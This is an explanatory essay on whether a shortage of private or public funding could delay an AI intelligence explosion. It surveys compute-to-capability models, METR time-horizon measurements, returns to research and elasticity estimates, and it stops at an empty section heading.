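# Could a shortage of money delay an intelligence explosion? Private capital, public funding and the pace of AI self-improvement

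## What an intelligence explosion is and what money buys

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates as a result. The idea dates from the 1960s, and most of the debate has been over the technical questions of whether machines could do such research and whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder to find. But AI research also costs money. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, spend it on chips, electricity and salaries, and much of it comes from investors and lenders who could stop supplying it. If they stopped, an intelligence explosion might come later or run more slowly. The loss of funding might also make no difference if AI companies could by then cover their costs from revenue or needed no more chips than they had.

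### The argument, old and new

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

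Good expected the machine to be very expensive, so he discussed what it would be worth. Three years earlier, in the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) had also guessed at how the cost would rise with ability. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but raising the cost by a further small percentage would reach "the baby Newton and better", and that machine could design a far more economical successor. Good had no data for these guesses. If he was right that reaching human level is expensive and progress after it is cheap, a shortage of money matters a great deal before the explosion and hardly at all during it.

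In the modern version, AI systems take over a laboratory's work task by task, so no single machine has to surpass everybody at everything. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts with systems that write code, analyse papers and generate training data. It then considers systems that might handle the entire development cycle, from choosing the research question to testing the new model. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay in an AI policy newsletter, describes the stage in between. Its author judged that models already coded better than many human researchers, but were unreliable at running experiments over several days and mostly failed to come up with interesting hypotheses. The author doubts that this last failing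 matters much at first, because a human researcher with a good idea could have a large number of automated junior researchers test it.

People call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for systems that improve without human help. The broad sense is more useful because it lets us measure the strength of the feedback instead of assuming it.

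The role of money depends heavily on that strength. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would still need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks the case for such growth is weak, partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the twenty-year case, companies would have to raise money from investors repeatedly. In the eighteen-month case, there would be little time to turn money raised after the start into working chips, so the equipment already in place would matter most.

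### Training, experiments and inference

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. A laboratory divides it among training, experiments and inference.

To train a model, chips process an enormous body of text, code and other examples and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers so that its output improves. A large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the laboratory pays for all of it before the model brings in any revenue.

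The laboratory uses experiments to decide what to train. A researcher with an idea for a better design or a cleaner dataset typically trains small models with and without the change, compares them, and then checks whether the gain holds at a larger size. Research compute is the compute used for both training and experiments.

Inference means running a model after training, for example to answer a paying customer's question. The same chips can largely be used for training, experiments and inference, so a laboratory short of money has to choose between serving customers, which brings in revenue this month, and running experiments, which may lead to a better model next year.

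Automated research complicates the division. An automated researcher is a running model, so a laboratory that wants ten thousand of them needs a large amount of inference compute for its own use, as well as compute for the experiments they propose. The METR researchers accordingly treat training compute, inference compute and experiments as separate bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, along with data. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

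### What money buys quickly, slowly or not at all

Progress in AI draws on research compute, researchers, data and algorithms. Money gets hold of each at a different speed.

A single company with cash can get compute quickly by renting chips in existing data centres, but the world as a whole can get more only after somebody makes more chips. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives an early example. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term. Over a longer period money did more, because it paid for better chips. He put the industry's research and development at $20 to $30 billion a year and a modern chip factory at more than $2 billion,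 and he warned that progress could slow once this funding levelled off. Those prices are long out of date, and a rich laboratory today can link far more chips together than anybody could in 1997, but outbidding a rival for existing chips still doesn't add to the world's supply.

Something similar holds for researchers. Hyperdimensional reports that laboratories offer their most sought-after staff pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. These offers move people between employers within weeks, but they fill one laboratory's vacancy by opening another's, and new researchers take years to train. Automation would change the role of money most here, because a laboratory whose AI systems can do research could get more research labour by buying more compute. Its supply of research labour would then depend on how easily it could get chips.

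How quickly money can buy data depends on the kind. A laboratory can fairly quickly license existing text or hire people to write examples and grade answers. Other data can be collected only as fast as the physical world allows. Hyperdimensional gives the example of robots, which might learn all manual work from enough recordings of human perception, but automated researchers in a data centre cannot go out and collect those recordings.

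Money pays for researchers and experiments, but the resulting improvement in algorithms is uncertain. Economists call such improvement algorithmic progress. According to Hyperdimensional, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the gain from it at roughly a factor of four a year for an individual laboratory, meaning that the same compute gives a model four times better than it otherwise would. Hyperdimensional then supposes that automation multiplies the number of researchers by ten. The yearly gain might also rise tenfold if a vast number of easy improvements have been missed only for lack of people to look for them, though Hyperdimensional considers this unlikely. The gain might only double, or rise by a fifth, if human researchers were already finding most of the practical improvements. METR's researchers say the most uncertain link in their own model of the feedback is a closely related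 one, from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress.

Because the inputs work together, spending heavily on only one of them may achieve little. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) illustrated this with electricity in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* If the cost of generating electricity fell almost to zero, consumers would notice only a minor change at first, since most of what they pay is for transporting it. An input that keeps lagging behind the others ends up limiting the whole process. So a laboratory that doubles its budget should not expect to double its progress, and one that loses half its budget may lose less than half its progress if it can cut its least productive spending.

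### Where the money comes from

A company's own cash flow is the money its business brings in after running costs. Investors cannot withdraw it, but it shrinks if customers spend less. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, can spend profits from shopping, software or advertising on data centres. A young AI laboratory has no older business to draw on.

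A company that sells shares gives up part of its ownership in return for cash it never has to pay back. This suits research with a distant and uncertain payoff. But how much the company can raise depends on what investors believe about the future, and they can change their minds within weeks.

A borrower owes interest and repayment on fixed dates whether or not its AI products have sold, so lenders usually want security, such as the chips themselves or a long contract with a reliable customer. Neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, usually buy those chips with borrowed money.

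In supplier finance, the seller helps the buyer to pay. A chip maker might buy shares in an AI laboratory, lend to it or let it pay later, and the laboratory uses this financing to buy the maker's chips. This gets chips into use sooner. It also ties the supplier's finances to the laboratory's, so if demand for AI falls, the supplier loses both sales and its investment.

Outside capital is money from investors and lenders, including suppliers when they invest or lend. Public funding comes from governments, which give grants, place orders, guarantee loans and sometimes build their own computers. They may do so for reasons that don't require a profit, such as defence.

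### Three questions, and some early answers

Whether a shortage of money could delay an intelligence explosion depends on three questions. Does money determine when AI can do AI research? Once AI is doing that research, does self-improvement need outside capital to continue? Does it matter whose money it is? A financing slowdown, meaning a fall in the growth or level of money available for AI, could delay the start by years but have no effect once self-improvement is under way.

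In 1998, Bostrom estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008. AI researchers might then wait up to another decade for machines that powerful, depending on their funding. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation for the field's long stagnation, which included the periods now called the AI winters. Computers kept getting cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast, so researchers went from using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. As a result, AI programs ran on about a million instructions per second for decades.

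Restoring the budgets of the 1960s would have bought a machine perhaps a few thousand times more powerful, but Bostrom's lowest estimate for human-level AI was a hundred million times the computing power researchers had. Money affected the pace, but no likely budget could have brought human-level AI forward to the 1980s. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed his lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ operations per second, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

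Bostrom expected the self-improvement loop to attract funding easily, because the value of improving AI further would shoot up once it reached human level. He was predicting that investors would be willing, which leaves open whether the loop would need them. In Hanson's growth model, total growth equals the share of capital devoted to making more capital, multiplied by the return on it. For the world economy of 1995, he estimated a share of 34% and a return of 10%, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. Likewise, an AI company funded only by its earnings can grow at a rate equal to the share it reinvests times its return, and it needs outside capital to grow faster. With a high enough return, outside capital stops mattering. Hanson doubted that any single technology could raise returns that much across the whole economy, because it would have to raise the return on even the worst project that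 anyone was still willing to fund. Extrapolating from past trends, he thought very fast growth was possible in about a century and a half.

Early writers disagreed, mostly implicitly, about who would pay. *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI*, a page from a forecasting tool of about 2008, concerned projects that imitate the brain. It set out the view that funders would come to see AI's immense value and spend about $3 billion, including around $500 million on computers. It compared the total to the cost of the Human Genome Project, a big public science programme. Bostrom put more weight on competition and profit, with enormous payoffs at every step, and also mentioned a strong military motive. Hanson explained how competition affects timing. When nobody owns the right to a future project, investors race to be first and start as soon as they expect an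 ordinary return, even if everyone would earn far more by waiting. A government or a monopolist without rivals would not face this pressure and might well begin later with the same sum to spend.

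## How spending on compute turns into capability

To estimate how long a shortage of money would delay AI progress, we need to know how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the most explicit attempt to work this out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the length of the tasks an AI system can do, and conclude that this length grows in proportion to research compute. If the growth rate of research compute halves, so does the growth rate of capability.

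### Measuring capability in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

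A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. They require no knowledge of an ongoing project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, the doubling time is 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of this speed-up comes from the change in tasks. The old set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, and the new one lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% while raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR had timed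 people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations. The first links the time horizon, Y, to training:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. Their product is effective compute. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so a better training method can help as much as doubling the number of chips. F is whatever rule turns effective compute into a time horizon.

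The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up algorithmic progress. The A in the denominator represents ideas getting harder to find as the algorithms improve, which slows progress.

Suppose a laboratory's experimental compute, E, grows by the same percentage every year. Progress in algorithmic efficiency, A, speeds up while E^λ grows faster than A^β and slows down while it grows more slowly, so the two eventually grow at the same rate. At that point, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, so if experiments are the only input, each doubling of experimental compute brings nearly one doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

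So more research compute lengthens the horizon both through larger training runs and through better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total. They also observe that research compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates up to 2025. From this they infer that F is a power law, which means that a given percentage increase in effective compute always brings the same percentage increase in the horizon. The result is a simple rule:

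growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of research compute

The constant c combines λ/β with how much effective compute lengthens the horizon. They estimate that doubling training compute without changing the algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%, and that doubling all research compute lengthens it by about 85% once the extra experiments have led to better algorithms.

Under this rule, a laboratory has to keep increasing its research compute to keep its horizon growing. If it uses the same amount every year, however large, its progress eventually fades.

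### Why harder milestones slip further

To study the possible effects of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025. They took its spending from tax filings and from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and converted dollars into operations, which required some guesswork about chips and prices. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows roughly as fast as before until 2028, then more slowly.

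The rule then predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

The delay varies by milestone because the slowdown starts in 2028. Milestones that AI systems reach before then are hardly delayed. After that, each doubling of the time horizon takes longer than it would have, so the delay grows with the number of doublings still needed. Longer tasks need more doublings. Higher reliability does too, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the doublings happen after the slowdown starts.

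### What happens if the budget freezes

A loss of investors could slow compute growth much more sharply than in OpenAI's projection. Suppose a laboratory's research compute doubles every six months and its time horizon doubles every four months. These numbers are invented, though the horizon's growth rate is close to METR's recent measurements. Each doubling of compute then comes with one and a half doublings of the horizon.

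Even if the laboratory's annual budget stops growing, its compute keeps growing because the price of computing falls. If cheaper chips add half a doubling a year, the horizon gains three quarters of a doubling a year, and its doubling time rises from 4 months to 16. A milestone five doublings away, such as going from one-day to 32-day tasks, then takes 80 months instead of 20, and a milestone two doublings away takes 32 months instead of 8.

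The price of compute matters a great deal here because it is the only source of growth left. In the example, the cost of a given computation halves every two years. The distant milestone would take 40 months if the cost halved every year, and 160 months if it halved every four years. If the budget shrank as fast as prices fell, compute would not grow at all. Moravec explained AI's long stagnation this way.

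A freeze across the whole industry could also slow the fall in prices, since chip makers would have less to spend on developing better chips. In the short run, prices might fall faster if the owners of idle chips lowered their rents. In the example, the laboratory rents its compute afresh each year, but a company that owned its chips and kept buying at a constant rate would still be adding to its stock.

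Even if all of these assumptions hold, 80 months is probably too long. The rule describes the rate at which progress eventually settles, but on the day of the freeze the algorithms are still improving at the old rate. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment to the new rate because, at compute's recent growth rate, half of the adjustment happens within months. But the second equation implies that the adjustment takes four times as long when compute grows a quarter as fast. With λ equal to 1 and λ/β equal to 0.95, the laboratory would reach the distant milestone after about 59 months, which is still a delay of more than three years.

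### How good is the evidence for the rule?

Compute and time horizons have both grown steadily, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. OpenAI's staff also grew about 1.6-fold a year, and any other input that grew steadily would fit the data as well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, and found them in two openly available families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes.

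For most of the comparison, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also had direct measurements of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though these were less careful than METR's usual evaluations. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope accounted for most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit.

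The horizons flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that the Llama models all trained on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size changed across the family. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the R² rose to 0.949. They still do not consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two families and some of the flattening may be real.

A curve that allows for flattening fits slightly better than a straight line. If the flattening is real, a shortage of compute matters more, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last and a laboratory has more left to buy when compute growth slows. Under this curve, the projected slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

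The test covers only the first equation, and the second is more doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers keep improving the algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge that their forecasts would hold only until such an explosion began.

When they also included human researchers as an input, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that calculation used the growth of OpenAI's human staff. If AI assistance made effective research labour double twice a year, as compute does in the frozen-budget example, the same formula would give a cut of about 34%. Compute would still matter a good deal, because training runs would still need it.

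It is also uncertain how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, close to Amodei's factor of four, but their 95% interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the projection behind the 2033 date was made. If it could finance the higher plans, the slowdown would start later or be milder, and the milestones would come sooner.

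### Can compute explain the faster progress?

If the rule were exact, the time horizon could grow faster only if research compute did too. With METR's 89-day doubling time, the horizon grows 2.2 times as fast as on the 196-day trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay citing Whitfill and colleagues, compute had been growing three- to fourfold a year. To explain the 89-day figure by itself, compute would have had to grow 11- to 21-fold a year.

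There is little sign of that, although the available figures are outsiders' guesses. A comment under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* estimates that the largest training systems have grown 12-fold every two years since 2022, or about 3.5-fold a year. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, speculates that the model took about 10²⁷ operations to train. That would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend, though perhaps above Anthropic's own. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* also raises the possibility that Mythos reflects an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

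*METR Time Horizons* offers a different explanation, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Laboratories at first gave this method only a small share of their compute, so they could scale it up very quickly without spending more overall. Once it takes a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The author expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, with models' horizons by then about ten times longer than under the old trend. On this account, the rule still holds. Reinforcement learning brought a one-off gain, and a later slowdown in financing would slow progress just as Whitfill and colleagues describe.

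By November 2026 there was no clear sign of this return. METR had warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Early in the year, a METR researcher had calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, or about half a working week, by the end of 2026.

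### More compute or more AI labour?

AI may have become a significant source of research labour. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

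This evidence has several weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

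Training compute is also only part of research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubled too. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once he accounts for this extra compute.

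According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the same assessment differently. He thinks more research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute, and that this rules out the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck. The second equation of Whitfill and colleagues is about as strict as such a theory can be. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will slow progress later. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic never tested what more labour does without more compute, which weakens Davidson's argument.

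The rule is therefore probably too strict, since compute growth cannot account for all of the recent speed-up and AI labour seems to have supplied some of it. But AI labour is also expensive, so the speed-up still depends on money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, which was 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. A laboratory with a frozen budget would have to trade compute for agents in this way.

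### From benchmark tasks to real research

An intelligence explosion depends on how well AI systems do research, which is messier than METR's tasks. As part of its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Success rates inside OpenAI are rising quickly but from a much lower level. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. Naam estimates from the company's data that the agents' 80% horizon on real work, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as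 long, and he finds that the gap is growing.

This gap makes funding more important, because a budget freeze delays harder milestones more. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Even if performance on real research improved as fast as performance on the benchmarks, it would need those five doublings to reach today's benchmark level. In the frozen-budget example, five doublings take 20 months at the old pace and between 59 and 80 months after the freeze.

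## Whether AI could improve itself without more compute

A budget freeze would delay research by years if progress depends on buying more compute. The delay would be much shorter if a software-only intelligence explosion had already begun, because a laboratory that had lost its investors could keep speeding up its research as long as it could pay for electricity and upkeep. Whether such an explosion is possible depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how well researchers can manage without more experiments.

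### The returns condition

Suppose AI systems do all of a laboratory's research and its stock of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements have already been made, so the next doubling takes more work. Economists summarise these two effects in a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

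If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much new research as the one before, but the laboratory also has twice as many researchers, so each doubling takes the same time. If the first took six months, every later one does too.

With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce but requires only 1.41 times as much cumulative effort. The doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, then 3, and in theory infinitely many fit into 21 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much cumulative effort. The doublings then take 6, 12 and 24 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

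The doublings can't continue forever, because software can't become infinitely efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) therefore includes an estimate of how far software is from its limits. It also allows for researchers getting in each other's way when many work in parallel.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

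The estimates are weak, as Ho and Whitfill stress, and their uncertainty ranges include values above and below 1. Researchers who measure effort by counting papers in one field miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and those who count a laboratory's own staff miss research done elsewhere. Some of the publications also rely on the same evidence. A Forethought report concluded in 2025 that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it and their own paper both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

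The constant λ/β in the second equation of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is the same quantity as r. The estimate for OpenAI was 0.95, just below the threshold, assuming that experiments were the only input. All the historical figures come from years when laboratories' compute grew very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

### How a shortage of experiments limits researchers

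More researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments by choosing and designing them better. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far this works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics in which σ is constant:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute.

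If today's K and L are both set to 1 and weighted equally, then at an elasticity of 0.5 the formula reduces to F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L). If the number of AI researchers (L) grows without limit while the number of chips (K) stays fixed, 1/L approaches zero and F approaches 2. The speed of research (F) can therefore at most double, however brilliant the researchers are. At an elasticity of 0.8 the limit is a 16-fold increase, and at 1 or above there is no limit.

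| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The thousandfold column is plausible. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level, assuming they cost the same to run as today's systems.

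A ceiling on research speed would still allow a burst of progress. A laboratory working at 16 times the normal speed would do a decade's research in seven and a half months, but it could not speed up further without more compute.

Whitfill and Wu also find that if σ is above 1, the returns condition is enough for explosive growth. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers alone could then produce it, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

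Limited compute can prevent an explosion even where it doesn't put a fixed limit on the speed of research. At an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no such limit, but an explosion still requires r multiplied by the weight on labour to exceed 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2. Tadepalli gives labour a weight of 0.55, so r must be above about 1.8, and most of the range from 1.2 to 1.9 falls short.

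Epoch AI argues in a post that if ideas and experiments are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short. Tom Davidson of Forethought quotes the post in his essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and illustrates the objection with an elasticity of about 0.83, which limits the speed-up to about 30-fold. Epoch adds that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly ideas and experiments depend on each other.

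Forethought's case for an intelligence explosion draws heavily on Besiroglu's estimates, but he is more sceptical. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with him and Ege Erdil, the two don't find an explosion plausible, although they expect AI eventually to make the economy double every year or two. Both worked on AI forecasts at Epoch before founding a company to automate work.

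The ceiling depends partly on an assumption in Whitfill and Wu's equations that better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. This may be wrong, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model may also halve the compute needed to test an idea. Researchers and experiments would then double together, so neither would become scarce relative to the other, and r above 1 would be enough whatever the elasticity.

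AI could improve itself without more compute only if small experiments remain informative. More efficient algorithms make a laboratory's best model more powerful. If the laboratory has to test ideas on something close to that model, its experiments have to keep up with it, and Whitfill and Wu point out that the number it can run then stays the same. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is therefore largely about how small a useful experiment can be.

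### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what companies buy. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift shows how easily compute replaces people. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek come from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

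Whitfill and Wu's first calculation used raw compute and gave an elasticity of 2.58, so there would be no ceiling. Their second used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute (by which they mean compute for experiments only) divided by its training compute. This gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

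The two answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that compute can replace labor. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

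The contradiction remained in most of the checks, including when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, or corrected for the possibility that a third factor drove both wages and compute use. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which is formally below the threshold. But with equal weights, that elasticity allows a speed-up of more than 300-fold, so the ceiling would hardly matter in practice.

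The data are a bigger worry, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute and assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The assumption is a particular problem for the second calculation, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on that calculation's result of −0.10. The first calculation's result of 2.58 applies only if the size of the frontier model doesn't matter.

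### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

A fixed supply of chips could also slow progress in algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some of the most important advances helped large training runs much more than small ones. These included the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which modern language models use, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data. Developers whose training runs kept growing became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those who stayed small gained far less.

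*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes from this work annual rates of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years, the first compounds to about 58-fold and the second to more than 9,500-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would make it harder both to discover new algorithms and to benefit from them.

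In the earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tested whether new algorithms had changed the rate at which models improve with size and data, and judged the effect negligible. Cunningham and colleagues instead side with Gundlach, and consider it settled that past progress favoured large scales.

They illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

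C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T², so automated researchers could invent much better algorithms that the laboratory could not use.

But past research may not show what researchers would look for with a fixed number of chips. Laboratories expected more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with no prospect of more chips would look for ways to get more from training runs of a given size, as academic groups already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement might then still be possible, through different methods.

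Self-improvement without more compute would probably be slower, at least at first. In an earlier analysis, Davidson lowered his estimate of r because researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. He compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while an OpenAI method that held performance fixed gave a doubling time of 16 months.

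Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that if algorithms help more at larger scales, a larger fixed budget could allow substantially more improvement. A company that had installed an enormous stock of chips before its funding stopped could then improve its AI much further than one that had stopped adding chips earlier.

### How strong the feedback is now

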